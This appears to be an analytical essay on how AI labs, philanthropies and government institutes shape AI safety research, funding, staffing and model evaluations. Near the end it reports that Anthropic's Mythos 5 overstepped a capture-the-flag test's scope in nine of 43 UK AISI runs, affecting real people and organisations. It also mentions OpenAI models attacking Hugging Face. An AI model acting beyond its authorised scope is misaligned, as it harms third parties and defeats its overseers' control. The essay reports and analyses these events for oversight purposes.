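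Safety researchers have practical reasons for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when new models appear so often. Peer reviewers in computer science are also unpaid and overloaded, and some have a chatbot do the review. In a good forum discussion, readers can find a mistake sooner than an anonymous reviewer would.

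The drawback is that fewer outsiders check the work. Computational linguists complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. In 2025, a group led by researchers at UK AISI compared studies of *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about 50 years earlier to teach apes language. They warned that a small, overlapping set of researchers, already worried about rogue AI, might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They wanted stricter methods because they took the risk seriously. Here a government institute was correcting a framing popular at the labs, whereas the citation counts suggest that influence flows from the labs.

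The labs review their papers before publication, but not always for accuracy. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications. The former employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. This is one anonymous account, and Transformer has ties to one side of the comparison because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the safety research done outside the labs. If the account is accurate, the labs' published papers are a biased sample of what their researchers wanted to study. Strauss and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite press reports that the company was holding back research for competitive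 reasons.

### Eleven works in one passage

Reading a single official passage by hand can show what each citation is for, which a count of thousands can't. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a good candidate. Singapore convened the meeting behind it in May that year, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including officials, academics and company staff. The document's passage on testing for dangerous capabilities cites 11 works.

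Six of the eleven come from the labs: the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper that put its ideas into practice, and four documents in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describe their own models or tests. The other five are the *International AI Safety Report*, a virology test led by SecureBio, an essay by Apollo Research, a paper led from Stanford, and the results of a public attack competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI.

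| Point in the passage | Works from labs | Works from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Testers need to look for dangerous capabilities | 2 | 1 |
| Models already have some of them | 1 | 1 |
| Developers can't rule out others | 3 | 0 |
| The science of testing is immature | 0 | 2 |
| Problems often come to light only after release | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

The *International AI Safety Report* also supports the last point, but the table counts it only once. Dividing credit for each paper equally among its authors makes little difference. The 2023 paper has 21 authors, 13 of whom worked at labs, so it counts as 0.62 of a lab paper. The labs' share becomes 5.62 out of 11, or 51%.

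The citations are split almost evenly between labs and outsiders, but the two groups are cited for different things. Lab papers help to define the problem, and lab documents supply most of the facts about particular models. All the doubts about whether the tests are good enough come from outside the labs. The three warnings that developers can't rule out dangerous abilities almost had to come from the labs, since they concern the labs' tests of their own products. Citations to these warnings are a sign of the labs' control over information, which is a different kind of power from persuading people that a framing is right.

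The passage also suggests some persuasion. Its list of capabilities includes close equivalents of six of the nine that Shevlane and colleagues named, among them deception, manipulation and automated AI research. Because it cites their paper, the resemblance is better evidence of influence than a matching list alone would be. Lab staff don't seem to have added the references to their own labs' work. Only four of the listed contributors name one of the three labs as their employer, and the three lead writers work elsewhere. One of the four, however, is Mary Phuong, the lead author of the 2024 DeepMind paper.

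One passage on a subject that the labs helped to create isn't typical of the whole *Consensus*. Its section on fake sexual images of children cites UNICEF and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. UNICEF's figures suggest that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images manipulated in this way within a year. The seven headings for the *Consensus*'s policy priorities include child safety and mental health as well as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. None of the seven is about discrimination, the subject on which the universities were furthest ahead of the companies.

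## Who pays for safety research

The labs helped pay for SecureBio's virology test, one of the five works in that passage counted as coming from outside the labs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists the test among the projects of the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and several philanthropies finance. Counting it as a lab work would raise the labs' total from six of the eleven works to seven. Authors' employers are easy to look up, but a count based on them leaves out who paid for a study and who suggested its subject.

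### The main funders

The labs' own teams may well be the most expensive part of safety research, once salaries and computing are included, but the labs don't publish comparable totals. One of the few public figures comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. According to press reports the next year, the team broke up without ever receiving that much.

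Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of safety research. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and recruiting people to the field, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was UK AISI's chief scientist in 2025.

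The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how much the main philanthropies give. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Its 2025 total for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it counts grants differently.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
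| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of all the giving in the bulletin for 2025 and a little over half for 2026.

Much of this money comes from people who have also invested in a lab. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) also invested in that round. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large share of OpenAI. Longview, which mainly advises other donors, is the only funder in the table without an obvious financial link to a lab. But investing in a lab doesn't determine what a donor will support.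 Tallinn's grant priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could cost Anthropic money.

The American and British institutes have much less to spend, but UK AISI runs a Challenge Fund for outside researchers and particularly welcomes proposals on its own priority areas. AISI says it publishes its research agenda partly to motivate other funders, so a government body is also trying to influence private funding.

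### Three sets of grants

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI fund the AI Safety Fund with Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page puts the fund at a little over $10 million but does not list each funder's contribution. The Meridian Institute administered the fund independently at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which is the companies' own association, now manages the money directly.

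In late 2024 the fund requested proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. Judging by their titles, seven of the projects concern biology or cyberattacks, and the others are mostly about overseeing AI agents. None appears to be about bias, emotional dependence or even synthetic content.

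Silva and Oduro argue that the labs' safety frameworks determine which tests get built, and that the tests then shape which research can get funding. They don't test this claim, but the AI Safety Fund's grants are consistent with it. The companies that pay for the fund include biological weapons and cyberattacks in their frameworks, and those two risks dominate its grants.

OpenAI chose the topics for its own grant programmes. In December 2023 it offered $10 million, with Schmidt, for research on controlling superhuman AI. One suggested topic was using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI published its first paper on that method the same day. Two years later it offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, a topic much closer to the case of the woman who stops seeing her friends. The OpenAI Foundation, a separate nonprofit with far more money, had announced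 $130 million in grants across all its causes by the time of the bulletin. Its work on AI covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people.

The Alignment Project is a public programme that UK AISI launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Its backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropies, and Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total has reached £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, but joined after UK AISI had published the topics for the first round. Anthropic was a backer from the start, but its share isn't public.

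UK AISI wrote the list of topics, and outside advisers guide the project's focus. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for research that is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, from a team likely to deliver it. To show that their work is actionable, applicants should consider how it fits "industry or regulatory needs". A panel assesses the full proposals, but each funder may also score them by its own criteria. As a funder, Anthropic could therefore have helped decide who won, but there is no public record of whether it did.

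Judging by the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, the companies funded more than research on their own methods. One grant went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, for a system designed to have as little agency as possible. Another went to economists, including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who study how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control. UK AISI now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

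### Anthropic's list and the government's call

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published in 2025, offers no funding. Members of the company's Alignment Science team described problems they thought were important, and the team sorted these into a "tasting menu" for other researchers. The list can still affect who gets funded, because UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* suggests that applicants to the Alignment Project look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

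Anthropic's team asked what technical work people could do now "that AI developers will find useful" for making future systems safe. Developers are therefore the main intended users of the research. The team focused on catastrophes, such as mass loss of life or a permanent loss of human control. A method for catching a model that sabotages code fits well on its list of research topics. A study of which patients get worse after talking to a chatbot has no obvious place there, and might be more useful to a regulator or a court than to a developer.

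The section on jailbreaks shows how a list can improve a measure while narrowing it. Anthropic wants tests to count only answers that would help someone do serious damage, rather than every answer a model would normally refuse. Profanity alone could then no longer produce an alarming score, but abusive messages would not count either. Anthropic cites two existing benchmarks as a promising start, and UK AISI staff helped make one of them.

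The Alignment Project's call has two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Two notices from the grants service ResearchConnect, *AISI Alignment Project* and an earlier one, list many of the subjects under these questions.

| Subject | Anthropic's list | Alignment Project's call |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI systems that might misbehave | Yes | Yes |
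| Interpretability | Yes | Yes |
| Better benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Flawed reward models | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaks by human users | Yes | Outside its two questions |
| Cryptography and complexity theory | No | Yes |
| Cognitive science | No | Yes |
| Discrimination | No | No |
| Emotional dependence | No | No |

The two lists overlap a good deal, but UK AISI didn't necessarily copy Anthropic. *AI control*, the idea of stopping a system that is actively trying to misbehave, owes much to Redwood Research. Anthropic cites Redwood's work, and Redwood's chief executive advises the Alignment Project. UK AISI also chose its subjects partly to be different. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* describes a deliberate focus on areas that the AI safety community underrates. The call brings in cryptographers and psychologists who might never have considered the problem, but it defines the problem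 much as Anthropic and Redwood had.

An alignment research fund need not pay for studies of hiring software. Its narrow scope is a problem only if other subjects lack comparable funding, and Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge offered much less money.

### Credits and fellowships

Suppose a doctoral student could either test whether one model can catch another sabotaging code or follow 500 users of companion chatbots for a year. The first project mostly requires access to models, and the Alignment Project offers grantees cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. The second requires participants, ethical approval and interviewers, none of which she can get with model credits. She may well choose the first project for that reason, even if nobody tells her to.

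A newcomer to AI safety might also apply for a fellowship. In 2019, Coefficient made its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became MATS, which trains people entering the field. The first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

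Many MATS mentors work at the labs, and others work at nonprofits or UK AISI. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship, in which its researchers pitch projects and fellows choose among them. Working on a mentor's project is a sensible way to learn, since beginners rarely know which problems are tractable. It is also probably the most effective of these ways to pass on a framing, because fellows learn the mentor's idea of a good question along with the methods, and may later supervise others.

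Early in 2025, Coefficient published a detailed funding call listing several priority research directions. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In his letter, Alexander Berger credits the call with contributing to the increase. He is also wary of funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors".

### The wealth of lab staff

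All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each founder was worth $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion. Anthropic has since gone public at a far higher valuation. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports Dario Amodei as saying that staff have also pledged shares worth billions and that the company is matching them.

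Not all of this will go to safety research. In his letter about the pledge, Amodei focused on extreme concentrations of wealth, and he praised the Gates Foundation and an American HIV programme for saving lives in poor countries. But if even a tenth of the $21 billion went to AI safety, that would be about twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

Pledges are much better documented than grants. Employees often put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity that let the donor recommend grants later. The charity reports the grants it makes but doesn't have to name the donor behind each one, so outsiders can't add up what Anthropic's staff have given to safety groups. Coefficient is preparing for a large amount of new philanthropic money but says it's unclear how much will arrive, or when.

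### METR and free access

METR takes no money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* page also rules out gifts made or directed by employees of frontier labs. In an earlier forum post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR has enough funding to be strict. It received about $17 million through the Audacious Project (2024), a philanthropic collaboration, and its *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Some of its support comes from early investors in Anthropic, through Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

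The labs do give METR free use of their models, and a theft in March 2026 gives some idea of what this can be worth. An attacker stole a credential and, over three weeks, used developer-donated credits that METR (2026) valued at about $600,000. That is less than 1% of the $71 million, so METR could probably pay for a lot of ordinary access if a lab stopped donating it.

But only a developer can give METR access to its unreleased models, their hidden reasoning, or versions without safeguards. Refusing money doesn't remove this dependence. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that the need for good relations with companies affected the project's design. For example, METR let companies drop out silently. It also showed its account of the theft to several of the companies before publication and made minor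 changes to the wording. These concessions are small, and the public knows about them because METR disclosed them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many evaluators grew with funding from effective altruism and remain close to industry. If Bak-Coleman is right, an evaluator that refuses the labs' money may still depend on a few donors who share some of the labs' ideas about risk.

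Other evaluators accept payment. Apollo Research (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in larger and older industries, and Epoch AI's *Support us* page discloses paid work for xAI and Anthropic. A fee agreed in advance and published might give a company less leverage than a favour it can withdraw. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial part of that standard by itself, but the operational part is much harder for any evaluator that needs unreleased models, unless a law guarantees access.

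### Gaps in the records

METR treats some information about its funding and its relationships with labs as confidential, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). That may be unavoidable for an organisation that handles companies' secrets, but outsiders therefore can't compare what each donor gives with what METR decides to study. Coefficient doesn't publish every grant either, and the labs don't publish the total value of the credits they give away.

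The most useful missing evidence is about research that nobody funded. The Alignment Project turned down more than 740 applications, and lists of winners can't show whether those applicants had different ideas about safety or just weaker proposals. UK AISI could publish the subjects and scores of the rejected proposals without naming anyone. Even that would leave out researchers who never applied because the call didn't include their subject.

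## Movement of staff between labs and government

Paul Christiano has worked at a lab, a nonprofit and a government institute, and has sat on a board that oversees a lab. After co-writing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the new US institute, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

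In September 2026 he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, helped automate the search for jailbreaks in 2023.

Christiano has also remained an adviser to the US testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from everything there that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluating models is the centre's main job, so the government has lost much of the benefit of his advice.

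### Who has moved where

| Date | Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center |
| Autumn 2023 | Jade Leung | OpenAI | British task force that became UK AISI |
| February 2024 | Elizabeth Kelly | White House | US AI Safety Institute, as director |
| 2024 | Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AISI |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | US AI Safety Institute |
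| 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell | Business; White House in Trump's first term | Anthropic's board |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns | Anthropic | CAISI, as director for four days |
| June 2026 | Dean Ball | Policy writing; earlier a Trump AI adviser | OpenAI |
| By September 2026 | An Anthropic employee | Anthropic | METR |
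| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | CAISI, where he remains an adviser | OpenAI Foundation's board |
| September 2026 | Sihao Huang | White House science office | Anthropic |
| By October 2026 | Thomas Lind | White House cyber office | OpenAI |

Most people in the table who moved from labs to government were researchers, while most who moved the other way had worked on policy. Elizabeth Kelly, for example, had helped develop President Biden's executive order on AI from the beginning, an official told TIME. As director of the US institute, she reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* page lists her current job as head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic.

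The labs have hired from both parties. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell to its board. He was deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House and had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors*. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Ball, who helped shape the current administration's early AI policies, leads a new OpenAI team working on policy and the company's internal governance.

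Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, co-led the state working group whose 2025 report informed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk. According to Anthropic, he became a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026 and later stepped down to join the company's staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* reported that his job includes managing relations with the US government.

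### Counting the moves

The largest list of names is *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group that opposes corporate influence on government. By August 2026, the list included 98 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry. OpenAI had hired 22 of them and Anthropic 14, according to the group's newsletter that month. The rest had gone to other companies, including chipmakers, consultancies and investment firms.

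The group looked for former officials who now work in AI, so it found only people who had made the move. Calculating how often officials move would also require the number who could have moved and the period covered. The 98 would be about one in ten of a pool of 1,000 senior officials, but only about one in 40 of a pool of 4,000. Interpreting that share would require a comparison, perhaps with the share who joined banks or law firms.

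Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, came closer to measuring a rate by starting with a group of officials, 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy. It found that most of the top ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to industry. The sample is small, and the outlet chose whom to include. Even so, the finding fits poorly with a remark by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, Sacks asked where Biden's AI staff had gone to work and answered "Anthropic". In the Revolving Door Project's broader count, OpenAI hired more former Biden officials than Anthropic did.

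None of these figures covers movement from labs into government, which matters more for the question of who defined the problems.

### Ideas and methods

A recruit can bring a lab's vocabulary and tools into an institute. Good evidence of this would be an unusual idea that appears in the recruit's earlier work and enters the institute's programme only after they arrive.

In 2018, when Irving was at OpenAI, he, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. The person may be unable to check a long argument, but each system has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's case, and the person may be able to check that step. The three researchers used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve, to argue that a judge with limited time could settle much harder questions this way than by working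 alone.

Irving later moved to DeepMind and then to UK AISI. In 2025, the institute published a sketch, co-written by Irving, of how debate could support a safety case, and the Alignment Project invited complexity theorists to apply for grants. Few other government bodies were likely to choose debate on their own. The idea had therefore moved from a lab into a public programme along with one of its inventors, although the institute also used it to attract researchers from complexity theory, a field the labs had largely neglected.

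Leung's case is more ambiguous. She co-wrote both 2023 papers on dangerous capabilities and joined the British task force shortly before it became the institute. The institute's first plan used the phrase "weapons acquisition", a category from one of those papers. But officials could have taken the phrase directly from the paper, and the plan appeared so soon after she arrived that much of it may have predated her.

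The most likely example of Christiano's influence on the US institute is its draft guidance on misuse, published three months after he joined. The guidance resembles the scheme he and ARC Evals were developing in 2023, but companies had already promised something similar in Seoul, so the institute would probably have heard of the idea without him.

Labs also bring in ideas by hiring people whom philanthropies paid to study the dangers of AI. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes almost seven years of work at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith was one of the main people studying these dangers there. His team investigated whether advanced AI would come soon, develop fast, have large effects and be dangerous, and he wrote reports on machines that seek power or scheme against people. At Anthropic, his job is to help design the character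 of its model, Claude, and the document that sets out how it should behave.

Carlsmith thought that shaping Claude's character might be the most useful thing he could do about AI risk, though he was uncertain. He still supported restraining the development of advanced AI. One argument he discussed against joining Anthropic was that outsiders may be better placed to push for restraint, since labs have strong incentives to resist it. Another was that Anthropic may already employ too much of the safety community's talent, which could lead to groupthink.

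### Loyalties

A former employee may also be lenient towards an old employer. It would be a sign of this if evaluators who had worked at OpenAI, for example, consistently judged its models more leniently than their colleagues did on the same evidence. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the institutes don't publish individual evaluators' judgements.

Public statements are weaker evidence, but Christiano's don't suggest loyalty to a company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, figures he described as subjective beliefs. Constantin (2026) reports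 in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, and said of some of the labs' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now".

He could be entirely independent of OpenAI and still define safety problems the same way when he moved to a new employer. Concern about loss of control was his main reason for joining the board. An institute that hired ten people with similar views might be very tough on the labs about loss of control and give little attention to biased hiring software. Conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't cover this, because nobody would be favouring a former employer.

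An institute can require staff to sell their shares in a company, which are an obvious source of bias, but social and career influences are harder to remove. An Anthropic employee who discussed the subject online thought that friends, a secure and prestigious job and the appeal of being an insider affected their judgement much more than the value of their shares did.

### The prospect of a job

Officials may also be lenient towards companies that could hire them later. In finance, *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared credit analysts' ratings with those from other agencies and found that analysts had given inflated ratings to companies that later hired them.

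The prospect of a future job can also make an official stricter, because being tough and competent may impress employers. A similar study of AI institutes would need a record of each official's decisions, but there are too few officials and published decisions for a reliable result.

Elizabeth Kelly made a testing agreement with Anthropic and later went to work there. The order of events alone doesn't show favouritism, because she also made one with OpenAI, and getting access to unreleased models was her institute's job. Easier terms for Anthropic or job discussions during the negotiations would be signs of favouritism, but there is no public evidence of either.

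The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) argues that former officials help AI companies win contracts and weaken regulation, and that a future Democratic administration shouldn't give them senior posts. The group points out that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Its concern about political influence is reasonable, but many of the officials it names worked on defence, computer chips or diplomacy. They may well help a lab sell to the Pentagon without affecting how a testing institute defines a jailbreak.

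Officials may have other motives too. A Chinese financial news report, 财联社's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), quotes Michelle Nie Duncan of the think tank Center for a New American Security. She says officials who want to shape how AI is governed often have more influence inside a lab. She also thinks the labs want better relations with an administration that can affect their contracts and exports.

### The need for expertise

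The main defence of this movement is that very few people know how to train or attack a frontier model, and most of them learned at a lab. A government that refused to hire them would have to rely even more on the companies' own accounts of their products. By recruiting people such as Irving and Leung, Britain gained expertise that the state had lacked. UK AISI jailbroke every system it had tested, which suggests that this expertise was useful and does not suggest that the institute was protecting its staff's former employers.

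This is a good argument for hiring former lab staff to run tests, but a weaker one for letting them choose what to test. Deciding whether to study emotional dependence or discrimination doesn't require experience training a frontier model. A psychologist or an employment lawyer could help make that choice and then work with an engineer on the test.

Collin Burns led OpenAI's research on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, then joined Anthropic in December 2024. In April 2026 he became director of CAISI, the US testing centre, but the administration pushed him out after four days, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Hansen, writing for the trade publication MeriTalk, cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal battle with the government. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic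 Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told the Daily Signal only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. He resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The centre still had no permanent leader in November, when ABC News also reported departures among its staff. Excluding Burns removed one possible conflict of interest, but it also contributed to turnover that must have made it harder for the centre to develop its own priorities.

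### The dispute over evaluators

In September 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the top companies. Critics also criticized outside evaluators of AI models, including individuals at METR, for their ties to effective altruism.

The most awkward case concerned METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board soon afterwards. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The timing answers much of the concern, but the answer would be more complete if METR or OpenAI also said when discussions about the appointment began. An investigator who expects their spouse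 to join a company's board may have much the same conflict of interest as if the spouse had already joined.

AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. The Anthropic employee who moved to METR, for example, knows how a lab works and may notice what an outsider would miss, but METR has to be careful about letting that person judge former colleagues' work.

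Ties to effective altruism are harder to assess because a tie can mean a job, a grant or a set of beliefs. Anthropic confirms that Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, served on the trust that helps choose its board, a formal role with real power. Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in Biden's White House, had a less direct tie. Georgetown University continued to pay his salary while he was in government, and the government reimbursed the university each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He came from CSET, a Georgetown research centre that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy is a foundation backed by Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor.

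Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's time in office through the reimbursement. Any influence the donors had came earlier, when they paid for almost all the work of the centre that employed him. Disclosure rules usually cover officials' employers and investments, so they may not reveal who financed the research on which an official built a career.

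## Who tests the models and chooses the tests

An evaluator with no ties to a lab still needs access to the lab's model, and usually has to accept the lab's terms to get it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that companies' control of data, logs and models lets them largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret it. This is a strong claim, best checked by examining each decision about a test separately.

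Labs do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different companies' cards, and some received funding from a developer whose models they helped evaluate. The count excludes any test that no card mentions.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) divides testers into in-house teams, contracted "second parties" and fully independent third parties. By that standard, an organisation that tests an unreleased model under an agreement with its developer is closer to a second party, even if it takes no money. Independent researchers who test a public product without asking permission can choose their own questions, but they can start only after the company has released it.

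### One test, from agreement to response

In 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and both organizations published accounts. METR tested the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release, and its account describes the terms of the testing in more detail.

UK AISI has no power to demand a model, so a lab can refuse the agreement that starts the process. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement that covered only the model's ability to do AI research and development. Some agreements also have an exit clause. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that such a clause may encourage a developer to take part, but lets it keep bad findings from the public, who would learn only that a review had taken place. If ten companies signed on these terms and three withdrew after bad results, the public would read seven reports with fairly good results.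 Readers might suspect that the other three did badly, but a company could also withdraw to protect a trade secret.

The developer also decides what access to give. UK AISI used Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so refusals and filters couldn't hide what the model could do. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could read its written reasoning. Evaluators often get less. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous, and that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

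Labs have reason to be cautious about outside access, because a criminal would want to steal a model without safeguards. The British defence think tank RUSI consulted 39 experts, some of them from labs, to work out the risks of each kind of access, and published the results in *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026).

Governments and labs both influence which subjects are tested. Hacking was already one of UK AISI's priorities. In November 2024, the British and American institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Governments had their own reasons to care about these subjects, but labs' frameworks also covered most of them.

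The labs describe outside testing as a supplement to their own. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders can "complement and support" both stages. The Forum accepts that outsiders can bring independent methods and expertise the lab lacks. But an outsider in this role mostly checks the lab's assessment of risks the lab chose to include in its framework, and a risk left out of the framework may have no internal assessment to check.

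The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designs its own tests, as its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains. AISI gave Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time.

METR depended much more on the developer. It based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests it chose itself, such as an open-ended research task.

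Labs also advise outsiders on what makes a good test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot answering a user's question. This advice is useful for testing models that now work as agents, but it comes from a company whose products will be tested.

UK AISI ran its challenge 43 times to measure a capability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had not set out to test for this worrying propensity.

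Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions is plausibly between about 11% and 35%. With a true rate of 21%, an evaluator who had time for only five runs would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A lab that limits an evaluator's time can therefore affect what the evaluator finds, even if it doesn't otherwise interfere with the test.

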